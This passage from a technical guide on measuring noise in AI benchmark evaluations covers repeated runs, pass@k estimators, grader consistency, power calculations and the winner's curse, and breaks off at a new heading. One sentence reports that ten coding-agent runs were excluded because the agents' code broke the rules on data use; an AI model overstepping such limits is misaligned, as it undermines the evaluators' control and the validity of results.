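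Changing the scoring method can raise the ratio. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, instead of checking whether its written answer was right. For models with one billion parameters, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. This method suits small models that rarely produce a correct answer, but it would not show whether an agent can complete a long task.

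### Variation beyond independent luck

The calculations so far assume that each item has a fixed success rate and that attempts are independent. The number of successes in m runs then follows a binomial distribution, with variance mp(1 − p). Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. They begin with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. They then let the success rate itself vary around the model's prediction according to a beta distribution. This makes the number of successes beta-binomial, with variance

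mp(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1) / (κ + 1)),

where a smaller κ means more excess variation. With ten runs and κ = 9, for example, the variance is 1.9 times the binomial value.

The beta-binomial model fitted much better on both benchmarks tested, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (agents using software tools). It hardly changed the ranking of agents, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents have similar scores. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, also found that the model fitted its data much better.

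A better fit does not show what causes the excess variation. An agent with a particular talent for one task will solve it in run after run, and a Rasch model has no term for such a talent. The beta-binomial version would treat those repeated successes as excess variation even if every run were independent.

For a single system, a simpler check is to compare the standard deviation of its total scores across runs with the run noise estimated from individual items. In the 500-item example, that estimate is 1.41 points. If items varied independently within each run, the standard deviation of the totals from ten runs would exceed 1.9 points only about one time in twenty. A larger value suggests that something, such as an overloaded server, affected many items in the same run.

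Running a benchmark ten times in one afternoon can miss changes from day to day, because the runs may all share the same conditions. *GardenBench* (2026) is designed to detect these changes by sending the same prompts to the same models at the same time every day. Daily runs are practical because each one costs less than $50.

### Success over several attempts

Repeated runs can also show how pass@k and pass^k change with the number of attempts. The obvious method is to treat c/m as an item's true success rate, but this makes pass@k too low on average and pass^k too high. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so that pass^2 is 25%. After two runs the estimated rate will be 0, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the average of its square is 37.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard unbiased estimators, which count combinations of attempts:

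pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over items of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. For an item that a system solves in eight of ten runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five attempts must include a success, while pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Both estimators need at least k runs.

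If pass@k is far above pass@1, the system can solve many tasks that it often fails on a single attempt. But guessing also raises pass@k. Someone who guesses at random five times on a question with four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once.

Pass^k shows how many tasks the system solves dependably. *GardenBench* cites a 2025 study by Mehta in which agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had a 60% success rate, the eight-run figure would be below 2%. If the agents always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, it would stay at 60%. The 25% therefore suggests that the agents solve some tasks dependably and others only some of the time.

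### An unchanged model as a control

Researchers increasingly ask which items a model gained or lost in training, as well as how its average score changed. To examine claims about individual items, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy, which served as a frozen control. Because the copy never changes, any gain or loss it appears to show comes from the measurement.

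This control was the unchanged model that lost nine problems and gained six when it was scored on single temperature-zero answers. A researcher who saw those figures for a trained model might conclude that training destroyed 1.5 abilities for each one it added. Xu and colleagues replaced the single answer with 128 sampled answers per problem. They recorded a problem as newly solved only if its success rate reached 59%, and as lost only if the rate fell below 41%. Between those limits, the problem kept its previous label. The unchanged model then showed one loss and no gains. Among the 1,163 borderline problems, the share that changed label fell from 18.9% to 0.8%.

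It is harder to tell whether training lets a model solve problems it previously could not. Under one published measure, a problem is "expanded" if the original model got no correct answer in k attempts and the trained model gets at least one. Xu and colleagues applied this measure with k = 128 to 60 recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one evaluation, the original model failed to solve 25 of them. When they evaluated the same model again, it solved seven of those 25, so 28% counted as "expanded" without any training.

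This happens because a model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate above zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. It then has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, even if it has learned nothing.

All seven false expansions rested on a single correct answer, so requiring two correct answers removed them. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model 11 times, because each of their training experiments began by evaluating it again. Treating each evaluation as "before" and each of the others as "after" gave 110 comparisons. Across these, 5.8% of unreached problems still counted as expansion under the two-answer rule, and 13.6% did in the worst comparison. One self-training method had scored 4.8% by this rule, no better than the frozen control. Requiring five correct answers reduced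 the false rate to 0.3% on AIME, but the right threshold depends on the benchmark and the number of attempts.

Xu and colleagues therefore dropped thresholds and tested each problem separately:

1. They pooled all 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem.
2. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the trained model's number of successes would be if its success rate had not risen.
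3. Because they were testing 60 problems at once, they adjusted the results to limit the expected share of false detections to 5%.
4. To check the method, they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. The test detected no gains in any of the 11 cases.

A few lucky answers have little effect on the result of this test. If the untrained model solves a problem in 14 of 1,408 attempts, chance alone would produce about one success in the next 128. Finding no false detections in step 4 is encouraging but not conclusive, because 11 trials cannot rule out a false-detection rate of up to 24%.

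With this test, training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three methods of training the model on its own answers improved results on zero to two. For the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments used only one small model, so they do not show whether self-training can ever extend what a model can do.

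The control needs enough repeats too. When Xu and colleagues estimated the false rate of the two-answer rule from four of their 11 evaluations, the result ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four. They needed nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 2 percentage points of the value from all 11. The control should also have as many checkpoints as the trained model, because a label can change by chance at each one. On the 1,163 problems, there were five false losses with two checkpoints and typically eight with four.

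A frozen control cannot reveal errors that appear only when a model's behaviour changes. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model learned its teacher's wordy style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made the most effective training method look like the most destructive. They had to find the problem by recording answer lengths at each checkpoint, because a frozen model does not become wordier.

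### Testing the grader

If a model grades the answers, grading the same stored answers several times shows how much of the variation between runs comes from the grader. Mustahsan and colleagues did not run this test on o4-mini, which graded their GAIA and FRAMES answers, but they expected it to add minimal variation.

A model judge's verdicts can vary a lot between runs when the answers are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that task. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most of the disagreement came from a few tasks. A majority vote needed 11 judgements to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and used two older models, so these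 figures may overstate the noise in ordinary grading with current models.

Even small grading noise can affect the ranking of models with close scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, regraded 200 stored answers per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in average scores was small compared with the range of scores across all models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

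For numerical marks, the intraclass correlation can show how much of the variance comes from the answers and how much from the grader. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark 20 solutions to a spacecraft-routing problem five times each. The correlation was 0.748 for a single mark and 0.937 for the average of five. If grading errors are independent, the average of k marks has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one mark. For five marks, this formula also gives 0.937.

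Grading errors are not always independent. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026) had Claude Opus mark 17 banking presentations twice at each of two stages of a project. The intraclass correlations were 0.77 and 0.78, with lower 95% limits of 0.31 and 0.44. The score of an unchanged presentation could easily move by 8 points out of 100. If the errors were independent, averaging over 17 presentations would reduce that margin to 1.9 points, but the observed shifts imply a margin of about 3.2, a rough figure because it rests on only two repeats. Presentations marked in the same session tended to move together. In one repeat, the five credit presentations gained an average of 5.6 points, while the other groups changed by 1.2 or less.

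Gibert and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet marked one set of presentations 13 points lower than it had five days earlier. They could not identify the cause, because the settings, tools or model version might have changed. A developer can guard against such shifts by regrading a fixed set of old answers with each new batch and by randomly assigning answers to grading sessions.

To measure how well graders agree on the same work, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends Cohen's kappa when the same two graders sort every item into categories, Fleiss' kappa for a larger panel, and Krippendorff's alpha when some marks are missing. All three correct for the agreement graders would reach by chance. In a hand-picked sample of 55 papers on evaluating agents, Caban found that 26 reported no such measure.

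A consistent grader can still be wrong, so developers should also compare its verdicts with expert judgement. *AlphaEval* did this on 1,000 marking decisions and found that its model grader agreed with a strict expert 85.0% of the time and with a lenient one 89.7% of the time. Developers can also submit work that should fail, an inexpensive test that can reveal persistent faults that repeated runs would miss. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks.

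Random grading errors are especially harmful when researchers count which items a model has gained and lost. Xu and colleagues therefore chose not to use a common fallback that takes the last number in an unfinished answer as the final result, which they describe as close to a coin flip when the reasoning stops partway. A consistently strict grader lowers the score, but it grades identical work the same way each time.

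### Removing flaky items

For tasks marked by automated tests, a developer can rerun the reference solution supplied with the benchmark, which requires no calls to a model. The reference solution should pass every time, so occasional failures point to a fault in the tests or their environment. Rare faults take many repeats to find. A test that wrongly fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row, and about a 5% chance of passing 60 times. The developer should also rerun solutions known to be wrong, which should always fail.

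This evidence does not depend on how any candidate scored, so the developer can repair or remove the faulty items without favouring one of them. Removing items because the system's own results on them vary is much riskier, since those are often the items where an improvement would show. If the developer in the 500-item example removed the 200 items that the system solves half the time, run noise would disappear and the intraclass correlation would rise to 1, but the current version and the better version would both score 66.7%.

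Selecting items in this way also makes the remaining benchmark look more reliable than it is. If the developer removes the items whose verdict changed between two runs, about 100 of the 200 uncertain ones will remain because their verdicts happened to match. The 400 remaining items show no variation between those two runs, but their overall score would have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points across new runs.

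There is some evidence that careful filtering helps. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by signal-to-noise ratio, and found that using only the top 16 improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. This method favours subjects that separate models well, not just those with steady scores. Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That link is weak, since about seven would be expected by chance.

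A developer who filters benchmark items should choose which to remove using one group of systems, then check the result on new runs of other systems. The developer should fix the removal rule before scoring any candidate and apply it to every version. Reporting scores with and without the removed items shows readers whether the filter changed the ranking.

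## Planning repeated runs

A developer who knows a benchmark's run noise and item noise can work out how many runs a comparison needs and whether the money would be better spent on new items.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

Suppose a system attempts each of N items K times and the developer averages all the results. Luck on individual attempts shrinks as K grows, but the spread between easy and hard items does not:

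variance of the mean score = (item variance + within-item variance / K) / N

In the 500-item example, the item variance is 0.14 and the within-item variance is 0.10, so one run has a total standard deviation of 2.19 points. Averaging five runs reduces it to √((0.14 + 0.02) / 500), or 1.79 points, but more runs cannot reduce it below the item noise of 1.67 points. Using the same 2,500 attempts on 2,500 different items would reduce the standard deviation to 0.98 points.

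An attempt at a new item reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeat reduces only run noise. But somebody has to write and check new items. If a new item costs as much as c attempts, then an item with K runs costs c + K, and a fixed budget buys fewer items as K rises. The variance is smallest when

K = √(c × within-item variance / item variance)

In the example, one run per item is best as long as a new item costs less than 2.8 times as much as an attempt. If it costs ten times as much, the formula gives 2.7 runs per item, which rounds to three. A budget worth 6,500 attempts would then buy 500 items with three runs each, for a standard deviation of 1.86 points. With the same budget, the standard deviation would be 2.02 points for 590 items with one run each and 2.15 points for 325 items with ten runs each.

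Most developers use a benchmark that somebody else built, so they cannot add items. They should still attempt every item once before repeating any. One run of all 500 items estimates the score on those items with a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Five runs of a random 100 also take 500 attempts, but the standard deviation is 3.6 points because the 100 may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Comparing two systems item by item

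Most development decisions depend on the difference between two scores, and reruns can help much more in estimating a difference than in estimating a single score. In a paired comparison, the developer averages each system's results on each item, then subtracts one average from the other. The mean of these differences over the N items is the estimated gain, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N.

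The higher the covariance between the two systems' item scores, the more item noise the subtraction removes, as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains. Separating what remains into its two parts gives:

variance of the difference = (variance of item gains + sum of the two within-item variances / K) / N

An item's gain is the difference between the two systems' true success rates on it. The better version from the previous section solves the 200 uncertain items 60% of the time instead of 50%, and so scores 64%. Its gain is 10 points on those 200 items and zero on the other 300, so the variance of the gain across items is only 0.0024. The two within-item variances add up to 0.196.

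| Standard error of the 4-point difference | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system attempts different items | 3.07 points | 2.50 points | 2.34 points |
| Both attempt the same items, paired | 1.99 points | 0.91 points | 0.22 points |

With pairing, five runs of 500 items are nearly as good as one run of 2,500 items, which would give 0.89 points. If adding a new item takes as many resources as ten attempts, the best number of runs per system rises from three to about 20.

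Reruns help less when a new version gains some items and loses others. Suppose it always solves 40 items that the current version never solves, but always fails 20 that the current version always solves. It also scores 64%, but the variance of its gains across items is 0.118. The standard error is 2.52 points with one run of each system and 1.78 with five, and it stays above 1.54 however many runs are added.

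With only one run of each system, the developer can use a shortcut called McNemar's test, which ignores items that both systems passed or both failed. If the new version alone solved b items and the old version alone solved a, the lead is roughly (b − a) / √(a + b) standard errors. For the version that improves all 200 uncertain items, the expected counts are b = 60 and a = 40, which gives a lead of 2.0 standard errors. With several runs, the developer should average each item's results before comparing the systems. Treating five runs of 500 items as 2,500 independent observations would make the standard error look too small.

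Jarmak describes an apparent gain that disappeared when the runs were repeated. One configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, but all of the lead came from one task, where the difference was 0.300. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the difference on that task was zero. The overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

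Pairing works only if both systems face the same items. In another of Jarmak's experiments, one system received the original code repository and the other received a transformed copy under the same task name. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the differences in results could have come from the repository.

### How much precision pairing adds in practice

Wang illustrates the gain in precision with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. A developer comparing two single runs without pairing needs an observed difference of 11 percentage points (about 18 problems) for significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points (three to seven problems). If the true difference equals the threshold, the observed difference will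 fall below it about half the time.

Wang also found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference between two single runs is close to √(p(1 − p) / N), the standard error of one system's own score. Used as a rule of thumb for planning, this formula gives 2.19 points for the incumbent in the 500-item example, compared with the 1.99 and 2.52 calculated above for the two new versions.

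The rule follows from Wang's finding that item success rates on many benchmarks have a beta distribution, with most rates close to 0 or 1. Under this pattern, half of the variance of a single score is run noise, so for a benchmark of N items, a developer can predict the standard deviation of the run noise from the average score p alone, as √(p(1 − p) / 2N).

The formula can be checked against the ten-run experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified. For the three models in the R2E-Gym framework, it predicts run noise of 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the measured values were 1.4 to 1.5. In the simpler framework, it predicts 1.2 to 1.5 points, but the measured values were 0.7 to 1.1. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a developer should still measure the noise. The balance between run noise and item noise also depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval,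 a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Item averages still contain some run noise, and subtracting it matters most when estimating item noise in a paired difference. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that skipping this correction with five answers per question gave errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

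Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where the first has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the second has a 61% chance. Enough runs would show that the second model is better. But if users take a majority vote over many answers, both models will score 100%. Developers should therefore measure the system as people will use it, and decide beforehand how large a gain has to be to matter.

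### How many runs a given difference needs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of size Δ, which should be the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. The developer also chooses a false-positive rate, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ. The false-positive rate is usually 5%, and 80% is a common target for power.

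With n runs of each system and run noise σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. For a true difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

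With the example's run noise of 1.41 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 8 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 32. Halving the difference quadruples the number of attempts, from 8,000 to 32,000.

| Runs of each system | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1.4 points |
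| 32 | 1.0 point |

Bjarnason and colleagues use the same formula with the median run noise in their experiments, 1.5 points, and get 9 and 36 runs. The number depends heavily on the system. For a 1-point difference, it ranges from 8 runs for their quietest configuration to 51 for their noisiest.

Two pilot runs on 500 items can measure σ well enough for planning. In the example, about 100 verdicts would change between the two runs, give or take 14, so the estimate of σ would fall between 1.31 and 1.51 points. Estimating σ from total scores takes many more runs. Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to use at least 20. Pilot runs can count towards the final number of runs if the developer uses them only to measure the noise and does not look at which system is ahead.

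With too few runs, developers miss real gains and overestimate the ones they detect. If a change truly adds 1 point, and the standard error of the measured gain is 0.89 points with five runs of each version, only a measured gain above 1.75 points is statistically significant. A gain that large appears about one time in five, and it overstates the true gain by at least 75%.

### What the result says about new items

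The formula has no term for item noise, so a significant result shows only that one system is better on these particular items. Suppose a new version always solves 35 items that the old one never solved, and always fails 25 that the old one always solved. Enough runs will establish its 2-point lead on the 500 items. As an estimate of the lead on other items of the same kind, however, 2 points has a standard error of 1.55 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain of this sort on new items would take about 2,350 items, even with unlimited runs. If the new version instead improves many items by a small amount each, the difference has little item noise, and eight runs of the 500 items would support nearly the same conclusion about new items.

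In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated their runs far more times than most studies do, but on a single task. They paired three coding agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. In each run, the agent receives a program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on one million flights that no agent sees.

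Ten of the 312 runs were excluded because the agents' code had broken the rules on using data. Among the rest, the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. If a developer had compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker one would have come out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases.

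They then tested the same agents with a larger model. It scored 0.0091 higher on average, or 7.1 standard errors, yet the smaller model would still score higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs. According to the power formula, detecting the difference between models would take about 21 runs per pairing, and detecting the largest gaps between agents on the same model would take roughly 39 to 113. They warn that they chose these gaps after seeing the results, which makes the gaps look easier to detect. A developer planning a test should instead calculate the number of runs from the smallest difference that matters.

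All the scores came from 2006 flights, and the agents had tuned their programs on data from the same year. On one million flights from 2007, the programs' gain over the starting program was only a third as large. The larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and the number of runs needed to detect it rose from 21 to about 82. This drop can reflect changes in the data between years as well as item noise, but it shows that a precisely measured gain can shrink on data from another period.

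### Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints

During training, a developer can use neighbouring checkpoints in place of some repeated runs. Wang analysed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified along the way. One scored higher throughout, but its lead was only 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis of single scores. Averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

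Averaging worked so well because item noise in the difference was only about a sixth of run noise. At that ratio, averaging five results per item should divide the standard error by about 2.1, which closely matches the rise from 1.7 to 3.5. Wang estimates that averaging 36 results per item would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

Comparing checkpoints from two training runs tells the developer about those particular runs, over the stretch that the checkpoints cover. It does not show that one training method is better than the other, because a second run with the same method could turn out differently. Jarmak cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from two systems trained with the same method and found significant differences, at the 5% level, in up to 26% of comparisons. To compare methods, the developer has to repeat the training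 as well as the benchmark.

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) averages model parameters instead of scores. At each evaluation, it merges the last few checkpoints by averaging their parameters, then tests the merged model. Training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint. If the random errors in the parameters are independent between checkpoints, merging N checkpoints divides the variance of those errors by N.

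Kendall's τ measures how steadily scores improve during training. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if the order is random. Merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks, but on MMLU it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The size of the increase varied, from almost nothing on GSM8K to a rise from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. On ten of the 14 benchmarks, τ was lower with 12 merged checkpoints than with eight.

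Merging checkpoints lets a developer test one model instead of several. That model's score still varies between runs. The merged model may also perform better than any of the checkpoints in it, so a developer who plans to release an unmerged checkpoint should test that checkpoint too.

Wang and colleagues deal with noise in the test itself by scoring models with pass@16 instead of a single answer. They ranked 12 small models before and after the same fine-tuning. Half of all pairs of models changed order when scored on single answers, no better than chance, compared with 23% under pass@16. Part of the improvement may come from using 16 answers instead of one. Pass@16 also measures something different from pass@1, so it is more useful for predicting what a model could do after further training than for measuring how often it succeeds now.

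### Seeds and timing

Each repeat needs a fresh random seed, and other incidental conditions, such as task order, can also vary between repeats. Jarmak recommends randomising these conditions and running both systems under the same ones in each repeat. The developer must decide how to pair the runs before seeing any results, since pairing them afterwards would bias the comparison.

When comparing two systems, alternating their runs can help more than adding runs. Suppose changes at a hosted service shift all scores by about 1 point from day to day. If the developer runs one system eight times on Monday and the other eight times on Tuesday, the shifts add about 1.4 points of error to the difference between their average scores, and more runs on the same two days will not reduce that error. If the developer instead runs both systems once a day for eight days, in random order, each day's shift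 affects both scores and cancels out of the difference.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not rule out such a shift because they tested the larger model a day after the smaller one. They had some reassurance from an earlier experiment in which the two models' runs overlapped in time. The gain was similar (0.0075), but with only eight runs of one model and nine of the other, it was 1.7 standard errors from zero.

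### Stopping early and rerunning bad results

The developer should fix the number of runs before starting. If they test for significance after each new pair of runs and stop at the first positive result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14% with five tests and 19% with ten. Stopping while the candidate is ahead also makes its gain look larger than it is. Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

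Rerunning a system only after a disappointing score biases the results, even if the developer keeps every score. Suppose a system's true average is 60%, its run noise is 1.41 points, and the developer runs it again only if the first score falls below 60%.

| What the developer does after a low first score | Average error in the reported score |
|---|---|
| Averages the two scores | +0.28 points |
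| Reports the second score | +0.56 points |
| Reports the better of the two | +0.68 points |

If a developer reruns a system only when its first score is low, averaging the two scores still leaves a bias in the system's favour, because the second run dilutes unlucky first scores but not lucky ones. Always running the system twice and averaging would avoid this bias. In a comparison, a developer who reruns only the candidate after a low score favours it over an equally good incumbent.

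Rerunning individual failed items inflates the score much more. If each failed item is retried once, an item with success rate p counts as solved with probability p + p(1 − p), so the average score rises by exactly the average within-item variance. In the 500-item example, this raises the score from 60% to 70%. A system that always solves the same 60% of items would gain nothing, so retrying favours systems whose results vary between runs.

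## Choosing the best of several candidates and reporting its score

A developer with several prompts, checkpoints or agent designs normally scores each one, keeps the highest scorer and reports its score. Choosing the highest scorer is usually sensible, but its reported score is too high on average, even when every individual score is unbiased. This effect is called the winner's curse.

### The size of the winner's curse

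Suppose the candidates' true success rates follow a normal distribution, and each measured score adds independent, normally distributed noise. Let h² be the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If a candidate scores x points above the group's average, the formula from Gao and colleagues gives it an expected true lead of h²x, and the remaining (1 − h²)x is luck.

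The winner has the highest of K scores, so its measured lead averages σκ, where κ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It follows that:

true lead of the winner = h²σκ

winner's curse = (1 − h²)σκ

The value of κ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. In the 500-item example, run noise is 1.41 points. If ten candidates are identical, h² is zero and σ equals the run noise, so the winner looks 2.2 points better than it is. Averaging five runs of each candidate reduces σ to 0.63 and the winner's curse to about 1.0 point.

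Real candidates usually differ somewhat. The next table assumes that their true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Candidates | Runs of each | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 points | 0.33 points | 0.65 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.67 points | 0.89 points | 1.78 points |
| 10 | 5 | 1.82 points | 1.30 points | 0.52 points |
| 50 | 1 | 3.90 points | 1.30 points | 2.60 points |

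The last two rows both use 50 runs, and their winners are equally good on average. But with 50 candidates and one run each, the winner's score is 2.60 points too high, five times the error with ten candidates and five runs each. With ten candidates and one run each, the winner is truly worse than the average candidate about one time in six.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated identical candidates on 500 items. With their item difficulties, the noise that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of about 1.93 points, so the formula can be compared with their results.

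| Identical candidates | Average excess in the best score, simulated | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |

An ordinary error bar does not solve the problem. In another of their simulations, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 scores contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed the true value lay above it. The intervals missed because they were centred on an inflated score, not because they were too narrow.

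A developer can estimate h² from the candidates' own results. The variance of the measured scores estimates σ², and item-by-item results from repeated runs give the noise variance. If ten single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.73 points and run noise has a standard deviation of 1.41, noise makes up two thirds of the variance and h² is roughly one third. The estimate is rough because ten scores give an imprecise value for σ. If σ is barely larger than run noise, the choice between candidates is close to random.

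### Why noisy candidates win too often

The formula assumes every candidate has the same noise. When noise differs, choosing the highest score favours the noisier candidates, because their scores are more extreme in both directions and only high scores are selected.

Suppose nine prompts each solve 275 of the 500 items every time, 50 half the time and 175 never. Their true rate is 60% and their run noise is 0.71 points. A tenth prompt performs like the original example, with 200 items that it solves half the time. Its true rate is also 60%, but its run noise is twice as large. It will have the highest score about 24% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equally noisy. If the developer selects it, the system will be less dependable, with a pass^5 of 41.3% compared with 55.3% for each of the others. Even if its true rate were 59%, the tenth prompt would have the highest score about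 8% of the time.

Unequal numbers of runs create the same bias. Suppose the candidates' true rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. One candidate scores 63% on a single run, and another averages 62% over five runs. Shrinking each score toward the group average according to its noise keeps a third of the first candidate's lead over that average and 71% of the second's. The estimates are then 61.0% and 61.4%, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. Developers should either run every candidate the same number of times or shrink the scores in this way before comparing them.

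*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior expectations about the options, as the calculation above does.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the effect regressional Goodhart. Choosing by an imperfect measure selects both for the goal and for the difference between the measure and the goal. This is a fairly mild problem when the noise is normally distributed and equal for every candidate, because the highest scorer still has the highest expected true rate. That isn't guaranteed when the measure has a persistent fault, because a candidate can win by exploiting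 the fault.

### When selection discards a better candidate

The winner's curse makes a score misleading, but a noisy score can also lead a developer to replace a better system with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often this happens in searches over hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training a model. At any point in such a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest error so far on validation data, which play the role of a selection set. A separate test set estimates its true error. They define two quantities:

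meta-overfitting = test error of the incumbent − its validation error

overtuning = test error of the incumbent − lowest test error of any incumbent so far

Suppose three configurations become the incumbent in turn.

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 0 |
| B | 18% | 21% | 3 points | 0 |
| C | 17% | 23% | 6 points | 2 points |

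Replacing A with B was a good decision, even though B's validation score was more misleading than A's. Replacing B with C was a bad decision. Meta-overfitting is the gap between validation score and real performance, which the winner's curse helps to create. Overtuning is the loss of real performance that the search had already found, so a search can have a lot of meta-overfitting without any overtuning.

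To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. In the example this is 2 / 1, or 2. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

They applied these measures to seven published collections of search results. Among searches that improved test performance by at least 0.001 at some point, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had a value above 1. The other 38.5% of searches were excluded because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is tiny. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all searches, not counting any excluded searches that also ended worse than they began. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches.

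One of those two collections, which contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation split with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data takes a turn as the validation set, reduced the odds by 38%. Flexible models were more prone to overtuning. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model. The odds also rose as a search went on, then levelled off.

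Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to decide which configuration to try next. In a comparison over 250 configurations, it produced overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the losses were smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that its statistical model of the results may smooth out some of the noise. A developer can also use such a model to choose the configuration with the best predicted score instead of the best measured one.

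Most of these searches involved small models trained on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to prompts or agents. But a fifth of 500 observations gives a validation set of 100 items, and developers often choose prompts and checkpoints using fewer.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

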